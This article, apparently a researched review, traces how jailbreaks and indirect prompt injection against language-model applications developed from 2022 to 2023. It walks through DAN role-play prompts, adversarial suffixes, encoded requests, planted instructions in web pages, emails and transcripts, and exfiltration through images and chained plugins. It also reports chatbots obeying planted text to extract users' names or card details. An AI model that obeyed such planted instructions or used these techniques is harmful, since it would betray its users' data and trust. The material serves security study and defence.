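# Jailbreaks and Indirect Prompt Injection: How Attacks on Language-Model Applications Changed from 2023 to 2026

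## The two attacks and how they differ

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection are two ways to attack a language-model application, such as a chatbot, an email assistant or a coding tool. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its safety rules forbid. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them when it reads that content for a user.

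Jailbreaks got most of the public attention when chatbots reached a mass audience in late 2022. By 2026 security researchers were more worried about indirect prompt injection, which relies on planted instructions. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) says it is widely considered the foremost security threat to AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over several steps by calling tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Researchers' concerns may have changed without a matching change in what attackers do, and loose use of the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" makes it hard to tell whether the attacks changed too.

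### How an application assembles what the model reads

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has no separate inputs for instructions and for the material to work on, so the application has to join everything the model needs into one text, called the context.

Take an email assistant. Its developer has written a system prompt, the standing instructions that go before anything the user types. The user asks for a summary of today's mail. The application fetches the messages and joins all three pieces, system prompt, request and messages, into one long string. Software cuts the string into tokens, and from the whole sequence the model computes a probability for each possible next token. With S for the system prompt, U for the user's message and R for the retrieved text, what the model computes is

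P(next token | S, U, R)

where S, U and R are stretches of a single sequence. Nothing in the calculation confines R to the role of material. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, describe the same design in chatbots that look up documents before they answer ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation). They trace prompt injection to this one property: when the model runs, it has no mechanism that separates trusted instructions from untrusted content.

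Older software had a similar flaw that programmers learned to fix. If a website builds a database query by joining its own code to whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type code too. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the query language. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's value to the database separately, so that the database never executes the value. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wished for a similar separation in language models, with instructions in one field and data in another. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, already had two such fields, and that text in the data field could still override the instructions. In April 2023 Willison added a note to the post saying that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

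Applications put markers in the context to show where the user's turn begins or where a tool's result ends. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned to give them weight. Willison summarises research on "role confusion", in which a model judges who is speaking partly by the style of the text. When the researchers reworded attack text so that it looked less like the style the model associates with a given role, average attack success in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%, although the two versions would have meant the same thing to a human reader. Willison (2025) also calls models "incapable of considering the source of the tokens" once they process them. That seems a little too strong, since training can teach a model to favour some sources over others, though it can't guarantee that the model always will.

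The confusion can occur without an attacker. An OpenAI employee, quoted in Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025), said that one of the company's speech models, when asked to read aloud a question about the capital of Italy, would often answer "Rome" instead. The series also describes a chatbot that a developer built on the documentation of Willison's own software. When the developer asked it for the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil, because it had followed a sample command in the software's release notes that told a model to play one. The documentation contained nothing about the meaning of life, but this kind of search always returns its nearest matches, however poor, and the release notes were the nearest.

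### One assistant, three attacks

Direct prompt injection falls between the jailbreak and indirect injection. A user overrides the developer's instructions, whether or not the model also breaks a safety rule. Four questions distinguish the attacks.

| | Who attacks? | Through which channel? | Who is harmed? | Which boundary fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The user's own message | Mostly people outside the conversation; also the model maker's reputation | Between what the safety rules allow and what they forbid |
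| Direct prompt injection | The user | The user's own message | Mostly the developer | Between the developer's authority and the user's |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | Content the model reads while serving the user | Mostly the user, or the user's employer | Between instructions and data |

Suppose a company's staff use an email assistant that can search the mailbox, read messages and send new ones. In the system prompt, the developer tells the assistant to help only with email and to keep the prompt confidential. The assistant runs on a model that an AI company trained to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons.

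An employee who wants that help might present the request as part of a story or ask the model to play a character. If the model complies, the employee has jailbroken it. This attack doesn't involve the mailbox, and the people at risk are those the employee might use the answer against.

The same employee might only want to see the system prompt, or to get homework done at the company's expense. Either is possible with a message that makes the model ignore the developer's instructions. This is direct prompt injection. It need not break any safety rule, since homework is harmless, but the developer bears the cost. An early case was a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Willison recorded at the time that within days of its release in September 2022, users had made it repeat its own instructions. One user got it to threaten to overthrow the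 president if he did not support remote work, which shows how easily an injection can produce output that a safety rule would forbid.

Now suppose the employee does nothing wrong. A stranger sends the company a message containing an instruction for the assistant to forward confidential sales figures to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the application fetches the messages, including the stranger's, and puts them into the model's context. If the model follows the instruction, it searches the mailbox and sends the figures. Willison has used nearly the same example for years.

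Indirect prompt injection involves three parties: the user, the application working for the user, and an outside attacker. The attacker needs no account with the product and never interacts with it directly, but can plant text long in advance in a product review or a support ticket. A filter that checks only the user's message won't catch the attack, because that message is an ordinary request. Ahmed and colleagues add that the model may trust retrieved text too much because it arrives by a route the developer built, and that a single document can reach every user whose question retrieves it.

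*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how little an outside attacker has to control. The attacker is a seller who wants a personal assistant to recommend a particular product. The seller can write only the content attached to that product, and has no control over the system prompt, the user's private information, the assistant's tools and permissions, or the public facts about the product. The seller does not know who the user is, but the assistant does, and the planted text directs it to use that knowledge in the seller's favour. The resulting recommendation can be accurate, and the user still makes the final choice, so the harm is much harder to spot than the theft of a spreadsheet.

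"Outsider" means someone outside the conversation, who may still be inside the organisation. Chang and colleagues include the case of an employee who plants an instruction in an internal email, which the company's system labels as trusted. They also show why nobody can recognise a planted instruction from its wording alone. In their example, a line in a document asks the reader to send a finished report to a given address. The line is part of the content to summarise if the user has asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. Likewise, an email that asks for details of a share offering may be a normal request from a colleague or an attack by a stranger. The third boundary in the table therefore depends on who has authority over the task.

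### How the attacks got their names

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, set to translate a text into French, instead followed an instruction inside the text. The next day Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. A few people had noticed the weakness earlier that year, and one had already used the phrase, but Willison's post popularized it. In these first examples the untrusted text came from the application's user, so the name first referred to direct prompt injection. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues extended the idea to text that the application retrieves.

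Meanwhile, many people had begun to use "prompt injection" to mean getting a chatbot to break its rules. Willison objected in a March 2024 post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". He reserved "prompt injection" for attacks through untrusted input that an application has concatenated with a developer's trusted prompt. Without that concatenation, an attempt to get around the safety filters built into the model itself is a jailbreak.

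He cared about the word because he thought the two attacks carried different risks. A jailbreak, he wrote, usually led to an embarrassing screenshot, and he knew of no real crime that had depended on one. Injection attacks the application, so the damage depends on what the application can do, and an assistant with access to a mailbox can do a lot. Confusing the two also caused practical problems. A company might buy a detector sold as protection against prompt injection but trained on jailbreaks. It would catch a disguised request for a napalm recipe but miss a plain request to forward the sales figures, because that request doesn't look forbidden. And people who disliked safety filters were dismissing injection as a dispute about censorship, even though it could expose their own password-reset emails.

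The concatenation test does not cleanly separate the two attacks, because most chatbots have a system prompt and so join nearly every message to trusted text. Willison acknowledged that many safety features are in the system prompt, such as ChatGPT's restrictions on the images it would generate, and that a user who overrides them performs an injection and a jailbreak at once. He also doubted that he could still rescue the term. However, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how a public exchange with Goodside, Willison and Greshake changed its author's mind about the definitions. The exchange began with a dispute over whether an attack that used invisible text counted as prompt injection.

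Distinguishing the attacks by who carries them out is more useful for tracing change over time than distinguishing them by concatenation. A user and a stranger have different goals and use different channels, and a defence against one may do nothing against the other.

### The rival classification

Two widely used security catalogues instead classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security, a vendor. One is from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation whose "Top 10" lists guide developers on what to fix first. The other is MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems maintained by the American research organisation MITRE.

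There is a case for putting both attacks under one heading. Both feed the model crafted input, and a single heading keeps the catalogue simple. Developers also have to assume that some input will get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model may do afterwards helps no matter who wrote that input. But Pillar Security points out that the single heading hides differences that matter when choosing a tool or designing a control. "Prompt injection protection" on a product page may refer to any of the three attacks. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* takes a middle view, treating the techniques as distinct but saying that each can enable the other. Ahmed and colleagues split jailbreaking itself, counting attempts to give the model a new persona as direct injection and leaving other jailbreaks out of their study.

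OWASP's choice matters more than most because people cite its ranking as evidence of what attackers do. Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions of its list for language-model applications, from 2023, 2025 and August 2026. CrowdStrike explains each item in version 1.1 of the 2023 list, where prompt injection is entry LLM01. SC Media reports that in the 2026 edition, sensitive information disclosure came second and excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its task requires.

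The 2026 edition was the first to use data on actual incidents. The project team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and repositories of AI harms, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Cyber Security News. A vote among practitioners made up about 75% of the ranking and the incidents about 25%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Under these weights, a risk with few incidents can still rank high. If votes and incidents were each scored from 0 to 1, a risk with a perfect vote and no incidents would total 0.75, and a risk with the maximum incident score would need more than two thirds of the maximum vote to beat it.

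OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, also reads it as a sign that defences are working. They may be right, but the count would be just as low if attackers seldom tried or victims seldom noticed. Some cases may also be classified under other categories. For example, a planted instruction that makes an assistant leak a mailbox could reasonably be classified as sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency.

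OWASP now also keeps a separate Top 10 for agents. Utter (2026), in *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s*, explains that the list for language-model applications covers the model layer, while the agent list covers the execution layer, where the model's outputs turn into actions. An indirect injection against an agent belongs to both layers, because it enters as text and causes damage through the agent's actions. Invicti (2026) notes that the prompt injection entry in the list for language-model applications now also covers attacks through images and other media, instructions that persist in a model's memory, and the extent of the damage an agent can do.

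First place in three editions therefore doesn't show how attacks were divided between jailbreaks and planted instructions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that users carried out 90 of 100 attacks under the heading in 2023 and third parties carried out 10, and that by 2026 the proportions had reversed. The heading would keep its rank because it would still cover 100 attacks.

### Five meanings of "dominant"

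Even with the attacks kept apart, "the dominant attack" could mean any of five things.

1. Attempts seen: the attack that people try most often. The count depends on where the observer stands. A chatbot's operator sees every message its users send, while a planted web page comes to light only when somebody scans the web for it or an agent stumbles on it.
2. Success per attempt: the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated test. Ahmed and colleagues warn that an aggregate rate mixes attacks which differ in mechanism and delivery, so a figure for "prompt injection" as a whole may describe none of them well.
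3. Vulnerabilities disclosed: the flaws that researchers report in real products. A flaw counts once, whether thousands of attackers used it or none did.
4. Harm done: money lost, data stolen, people hurt. This is what matters most and what anyone outside the affected companies can see least of.
5. What defenders put first: where security teams spend money and what they rank highest. OWASP's vote measures this. Its incident collection, which draws on both vulnerability databases and harm repositories, mixes the third meaning with the fourth.

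The two attacks can easily rank differently by number of attempts and by total harm. Total harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the success rate, times the average damage per success. Suppose there are a million jailbreak attempts and a thousand planted instructions in a month, and 1% of each succeed. That gives ten thousand successful jailbreaks and ten successful injections. If nearly all the jailbreaks lead to nothing more than a screenshot, while each injection empties a company's mailbox, the injections may well cause more total harm. But a single jailbreak that gave real help with a weapon could make jailbreaks the more harmful attack overall.

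## 2022 to 2023: users try to bypass chatbots' rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a chat window. The model's context held little except OpenAI's instructions and the conversation. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that users controlled only their own messages. An attacker could get text into someone else's conversation only by persuading that user to paste it in.

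The chat window also limited the damage. The model could reply, but it couldn't send an email or open a file, so an attack could only produce text. That text could still do serious harm if it gave real help with a crime.

The new Bing, which Microsoft (2023) launched that February, was an early exception because it summarised web search results, so pages written by strangers entered its context. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection the same month. But the best-known attacks of the year still came from users. The success rates of those attacks were measured on models that are long out of date, and leading models have since become much harder to jailbreak.

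### Overriding the developer's instructions

OpenAI knew before it released ChatGPT that a user's input could override a developer's prompt. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, four months before Willison wrote about it.

On 17 November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published *Ignore Previous Prompt*, which measured how often prompt injection worked on GPT-3. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of examples, each the sort of instruction a developer might write for a small application, such as a grammar corrector. To these they added user input meant to make the model either drop its task and print a string chosen by the attacker ("goal hijacking") or print the developer's prompt ("prompt leaking"). Software assembled each attack from interchangeable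 parts, so the researchers could change one part and see its effect.

Goal hijacking succeeded against text-davinci-002, the most capable version tested, 70.0% of the time with a harmless string, 58.6% with a hateful one and 49.3% with a violent one. Prompt leaking succeeded less often, 23.6% of the time with the best of three phrasings and 2.9% with the worst.

Perez and Ribeiro concluded from the low success rate of hijacking on the smallest model that more capable models were more vulnerable. Among the older versions, hijacking succeeded 13.8% of the time on the smallest model and 30.5% on the largest, davinci. The rate nearly doubled, to 58.6%, between davinci's first and second versions, which suggests that changes in training mattered at least as much as size.

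A real case of prompt leaking became public within days of the Bing chatbot's launch. On 9 February 2023, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to print what looked like its system prompt. Willison (2023) quoted some of the rules the same day. They named the chat mode Sydney and forbade it to disclose that name. They also required it to decline requests to see or change the rules, because they were "confidential and permanent".

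A chatbot can invent plausible rules, and The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the printed text might be made up or out of date. But Liu reported that the chatbot recited similar text each time, which would be unlikely if it were inventing the rules, and another student later confirmed the leak by posing as an OpenAI developer. BGR reported that Microsoft then said the rules were real and "part of an evolving list of controls". The secret name, Sydney, had already been public for months. Fortune (2023) found a November 2022 post on Microsoft's support forum in which a user in India complained about a chatbot by that name.

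In December 2023 visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, found that they could make its sales chatbot give answers the dealer had not intended. One of them, Chris Bakke, told it to call every reply a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. He then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, whose list price started at $58,195. The chatbot accepted, according to VentureBeat, and similar incidents followed at other dealerships that used it.

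The chatbot came from Fullpath, which supplied hundreds of dealers. Fullpath's chief executive first learned of the trouble from an automated alert about unusual traffic, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). Fullpath shut down the Watsonville bot. Futurism reports that the offer wasn't legally binding, so the damage was mostly embarrassment.

The chief executive also said that most of the people who tried had failed. That may well be true, but a single success was enough to produce a screenshot that could spread. The Autopian could not confirm that the screenshots were authentic. When its staff tried the chatbots about a day after the first reports, the chatbots refused to answer any question that wasn't about cars.

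### Role-play prompts and the people who shared them

Other users wanted to get past the safety rules. The best-known jailbreak of the period was DAN, for "do anything now", which asked ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. The earliest copy that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found for *Do Anything Now* appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. A month later, variants were circulating on other Reddit forums and on Discord, a chat platform. The original and its close variants stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching ChatGPT. By then users had written longer prompts that combined the role-play with other devices, such as pretending the model was in a special developer mode. These prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the plain versions.

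DAN was one of many families of jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Users of those platforms had identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 families, only 11 of which had nine or more prompts.

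Most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 did so only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, including one that refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days. Some Discord users asked others not to pass their prompts on, to avoid detection. From September 2023, most newly shared jailbreaks appeared on websites, where users had begun to offer a prompt and a model together as a kind of service.

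These figures count the prompts that people published, not how often anyone used them.

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 large families. They combined each of these 55 prompts with 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 kinds of use that OpenAI prohibited, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 samples. On GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the average attack success rate was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. Five prompts had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

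The averages overstate the jailbreaks' effect. GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the same questions without a jailbreak, because the prohibited uses included some, such as financial advice and political lobbying, that the model often didn't refuse. The average jailbreak prompt raised that rate by 27.5 percentage points. Some prompts backfired. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote a set of campaign emails when asked plainly but declined when the same request came with a jailbreak.

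### Why safety training failed

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. Researchers still use this explanation; for example, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from it. The explanation begins with how companies train a chatbot. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Companies then train it to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests.

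The first cause is competing objectives. The three kinds of training usually push the model towards the same reply, but an attacker can write a message that makes them conflict. For example, the message might demand a harmless-looking format that an ordinary refusal doesn't fit. Instruction training makes the model more likely to meet the demand. Once the reply has started cooperatively, pretraining makes the model more likely to continue that way, because ordinary text seldom changes direction so abruptly. DAN exploited the same conflict through its dense instructions on how to play the character.

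Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the attacks' demands. One attack succeeded on 22% of requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when they replaced its demand with a neutral one. Another attack's success rate fell from 25% to zero when they reversed its rules.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training doesn't extend as far as the model's abilities because pretraining covers many more kinds of text. For example, a model may have learned to read requests in an unusual encoding, while the examples that taught it to refuse were probably all in more natural language. It can then answer an encoded request without its refusal training taking effect.

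In the main experiment, the attacker could only type into a chat and had no access to the system prompt or the model's internals. Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on 32 unsafe requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. Four of the methods were popular prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website. The researchers labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that succeeded.

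| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Most successful role-play prompt from the website | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Request and reply in an unusual encoding | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The encoded requests are the best evidence for the second cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from them because it couldn't decode them, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could decode them and answered about a third, so its greater ability made it vulnerable to an attack that didn't work on the older model.

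None of the role-play attacks worked on Claude, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. The training was too broad, since Claude refused even a harmless request placed inside one of these role-play prompts. It was also too narrow to stop other kinds of attack. The strongest, which combined several simple techniques, succeeded on 81% of requests to Claude and 94% of requests to GPT-4.

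To check that their attacks weren't tuned to the 32 requests, the researchers ran the best three on 317 new requests that both models had refused when asked plainly. The share of these requests for which at least one of the three attacks worked was 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because scaling up doesn't remove a conflict between training objectives, and it adds new abilities that safety training has to cover. They also thought that safeguards needed to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode a message can't detect that it is dangerous.

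They acknowledge that their evidence for the two causes is indirect, because the companies kept the models' details private. Attacks built on the two ideas worked and the altered versions mostly failed, which fits their explanation. But the results on scale only partly support their argument. Role-play prompts were less effective on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the newer model had lost some weaknesses while gaining others.

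### Attacks found by computer

People wrote DAN and similar jailbreaks by hand, but Zou and colleagues showed that a computer could find jailbreaks automatically. Their attack adds a suffix to the unchanged forbidden request, a string of tokens that need not make sense to a human. A program searches for a suffix that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. After agreeing, the model tends to continue, much as it does in jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives.

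The search requires access to a model's internals, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't give to outsiders. So the researchers ran it on smaller models that anyone could download, using 25 harmful requests. They then attached the resulting suffixes to 388 different requests and sent these to the commercial models. The table shows how often the models tried to comply. The four suffixes in its last column are three short ones and one made by joining them.

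| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

A suffix found on one model also worked on others whose internals the attacker had never seen, so keeping a model's internals private was only a partial defence. The same suffix worked across many kinds of request, which made it close to a universal jailbreak.

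The transfer was uneven, however. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models resisted the attacks poorly because Vicuna, one of the models used in the search, had been trained on ChatGPT's output. If so, part of the transfer came from Vicuna's similarity to the GPT models. The scoring for PaLM 2 also favors the attacks, because the researchers checked eight replies to each request and counted a success if any one complied. Human effort still helped, since nearly all the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 succeeded after one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each.

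### The first patches

OpenAI was already responding to the prompts in circulation. Shen and colleagues retested their collection of jailbreak prompts on the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023 and found that about 71% of them now succeeded less than 10% of the time. They suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

Despite this protection, the most effective jailbreaks still succeeded 47.7% of the time, rising to 85.7% when the researchers changed a tenth of the words. The safeguard apparently recognised particular texts better than it recognised their purpose, the same weakness that Wei and colleagues had found in safety training.

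Separate filters did little better. Shen and colleagues tested three that developers could add around a model. OpenAI's moderation service lowered the attack success rate by 9.1 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9.

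## 2023: instructions planted in web pages and documents

Early in 2023, chatbots gained more ways to read text written by strangers. Bing Chat could search the web and, with the user's permission, read the page on screen from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. In late March OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services such as flight searches and mailboxes. Only a small group got them at first, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI cited new security risks as the reason. The public release of plugins and web browsing began on 12 May, according to *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4* (Losey, 2023).

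Willison had warned in April that tools like these made prompt injection genuinely dangerous, where before it had mostly been a curiosity.

### How planted text leads to an action

An indirect prompt injection goes through four stages.

1. Someone places text where an application is likely to read it, such as a web page, a code repository or an email. People need not be able to see it, since a model can read white letters on a white background.
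2. The application retrieves the text for a user who suspects nothing. The user may have asked for a summary, or searched for something the page is about.
3. The model takes the text as an instruction, although the user meant it only as material to read.
4. The model acts on the instruction. A chatbot without tools can only change what it tells the user, but one with tools may also open private files or send data out.

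The attack can fail at any stage. A search may never return the page, the model may ignore the instruction, or the application may ask the user to approve the action. But the planted text can be short. Greshake (2023) noted in slides for the Black Hat security conference that about 1% of the context can be enough.

### Mock applications and Bing Chat

*Not what you've signed up for* was the first systematic study of indirect prompt injection, and Wang and colleagues still cited it for the definition in 2026. The attacker it describes needs almost no knowledge of the model, and can either wait for a search to find the planted text or send it by email.

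Before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, the researchers built mock applications based on their guess at what future products would look like. The applications were chat assistants that ran on OpenAI's models and had tools for searching, opening web addresses, handling email and saving notes. Every tool returned content the researchers had prepared, and none could reach a real website or mailbox.

In Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, Greshake said that the researchers got access to Bing Chat after posting the preprint and found that the attack worked there too. They tested the attack through the Edge sidebar with files on their own computers, so no other user could come across the planted text. They also tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

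| Harm | What the researchers demonstrated | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | The chatbot drew out the user's name and put it in a link to the attacker | Mock application and Bing Chat |
| Fraud | The chatbot told the user to verify an account to claim a free gift card | Bing Chat |
| Malicious links | The chatbot presented a link as an urgent browser update | Bing Chat |
| False or biased answers | The chatbot denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
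| Loss of service | The chatbot timed out, or returned links without any text | Bing Chat |
| Altered code suggestions | Text in a software package influenced the suggested code | GitHub Copilot |
| Spread | An email assistant sent the planted text on to the user's contacts | Mock application |
| Persistence | The assistant saved the text in its notes and obeyed it again in a later session | Mock application |
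| Remote control | The assistant fetched new orders from the attacker's server | Mock application |

The data theft test on Bing Chat simulated a government trying to identify a journalist or whistle-blower. The planted text told the chatbot to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but did not need to specify how. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and work. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name, and it later pressed them to follow a link that carried the name in disguised form. Because researchers played the user, the test did not measure how many people Bing Chat would have fooled.

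Bing Chat also ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but it followed such prompts when they came from a web page. Microsoft's filter apparently checked what users typed but not what the chatbot retrieved. The first version of the paper left open whether the attack would work as well on models trained with human feedback. Bing Chat followed the planted text even though it ran on GPT-4, which had that training.

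The three most alarming results (spread, persistence and remote control) all came from mock applications. They show that a model would carry out its part in an attack if a product gave it the right tools, but not that a real email service would have let the text through. Greshake's conference slides still listed self-spreading text under future attacks.

The paper gives no success rates. The researchers thought a fair measurement would have to cover many different questions and whole conversations, and they left it to later work. But they reported that the planted texts were easy to write and often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. GitHub Copilot was the exception, where the effect weakened a lot when they put the text in a larger program.

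### One text can reach many users

A jailbreak works only in the session where someone types it. People shared the DAN prompt widely, but each user had to paste it into a chat, and did so because they wanted the result. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page or document writes it once, and it can affect users who never agreed to it.

A planted instruction can be worthwhile to an attacker even at a success rate that would make a jailbreak a nuisance to use. If an application retrieves a planted text for 10,000 users and the model obeys it 1% of the time, that one text affects 100 people. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time takes about 100 attempts to produce a single forbidden answer.

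The attacker doesn't need to own a popular website. Greshake told Vice that a comment on somebody else's page could be enough. The same method can also target a few chosen people, for example through a page that journalists covering a certain subject are likely to read.

This reach was limited in 2023. The Edge sidebar was optional and read only what the user had open, and the planted text stopped affecting the model once the user cleared the conversation and closed the page. A website owner who found the text could delete it for everyone at once. Text that spread by email or stayed in a model's notes would not have had some of these limits.

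### Demonstrations on live products

The researchers had kept their planted text off the public web, but some academics put harmless versions on their own public pages, where anyone's chatbot could have read them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, added a line in white text to his online biography, asking Bing to mention cows. An AI-generated biography of him later said that he had won several awards "but unfortunately none for his work with cows", according to MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023). Mark Riedl hid a similar line on his profile page that called him an expert on time travel, and Willison reported that Bing then described him as one. These are only two anecdotes, so they don't show how often such text worked.

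In Greshake's own demonstration, Bing Chat posed as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products and tried to get the user's credit card details. For the attack to work, the user only had to open a prepared page in Edge with the chatbot running.

Attacks on ChatGPT's plugins appeared within days of the plugins' public release. Security researcher Johann Rehberger published several on his blog, Embrace the Red. In one, described in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, he added instructions to the end of a video's transcript. When a plugin fetched the transcript, ChatGPT took on a new character and began telling jokes. Willison (2023) called it the first attack on a ChatGPT plugin he had seen "in the wild", although Rehberger had planted the text in his own video.

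Rehberger then noticed that text fetched by one plugin could trigger another. A web page made ChatGPT search for flights without the user asking. A flight search is harmless, so he looked for a more powerful plugin and found one from Zapier, a company that connects online services. The plugin could read users' email with their permission.

Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes the resulting attack. The user asked ChatGPT to read a web page, and the browsing plugin fetched the page, including the planted text. ChatGPT then used Zapier's plugin to open the user's latest email, summarised it, and sent the summary to the attacker's server through the browsing plugin. Both plugins worked as designed. ChatGPT had the user's authority over both and used it for the attacker, which security engineers call a "confused deputy" problem. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have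 your email stolen*, Willison called it the first working plugin attack he had seen that stole private data.

Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reported that hidden instructions in PDF files, like those in web pages, could trigger other plugins.

### How the companies responded

Microsoft told Vice that it was taking action to protect customers and that the technique worked only in a preview version of Edge. It also stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub's hosting service. MIT Technology Review quoted Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work, as saying that there was "no silver bullet at this point". Google and OpenAI declined to comment to the magazine. OpenAI had been more hopeful in documentation published around the start of March, where it wrote that marking the source of each piece of text could help to "mitigate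 and eventually solve injections".

The companies did better at stopping data from leaking out. Rehberger found that planted text could make Bing Chat display an image from an attacker's server, with private text in the image's address. The browser requested the image automatically, so the attacker received the text without the user clicking anything. He reported this to Microsoft on 8 April, and on 15 June the company told him it had a fix, according to Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat*. The fix seemed to work mainly by allowing images from only a few trusted addresses. The model could presumably still obey planted text, but it could no longer send data out this way. Anthropic closed the same leak in its chatbot, according to Embrace the Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*.

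OpenAI took longer to act. Rehberger reported the leak in ChatGPT on 9 April, and the company classed it as "won't fix", according to Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. In December, OpenAI began checking each image's address before displaying the image. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* found that the iPhone app lacked this protection and that the web version still let small amounts of data through.

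Plugins also raised the question of who should ask the user for permission. Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to log in, because planted text could have made ChatGPT approve a request inside the chat. OpenAI announced that it would reject plugins that acted without asking the user first. But Rehberger soon found an approved plugin through which a web page could make a programmer's private code public. He wrote in Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* that the rule did not seem to be enforced, and that he had contacted OpenAI at least four times with little result.

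None of these measures taught a model to distinguish instructions from the material it was processing. *Not what you've signed up for* explains why filtering retrieved text might not solve that problem either. A simple filter may miss a disguised instruction, while a model capable enough to decode it may follow it.

### Why the attack stayed in the background

In April 2023, MIT Technology Review called planted instructions a far bigger problem than jailbreaking, but one that was still "lying ahead of us". The worst attacks needed products that were new or not yet on sale.

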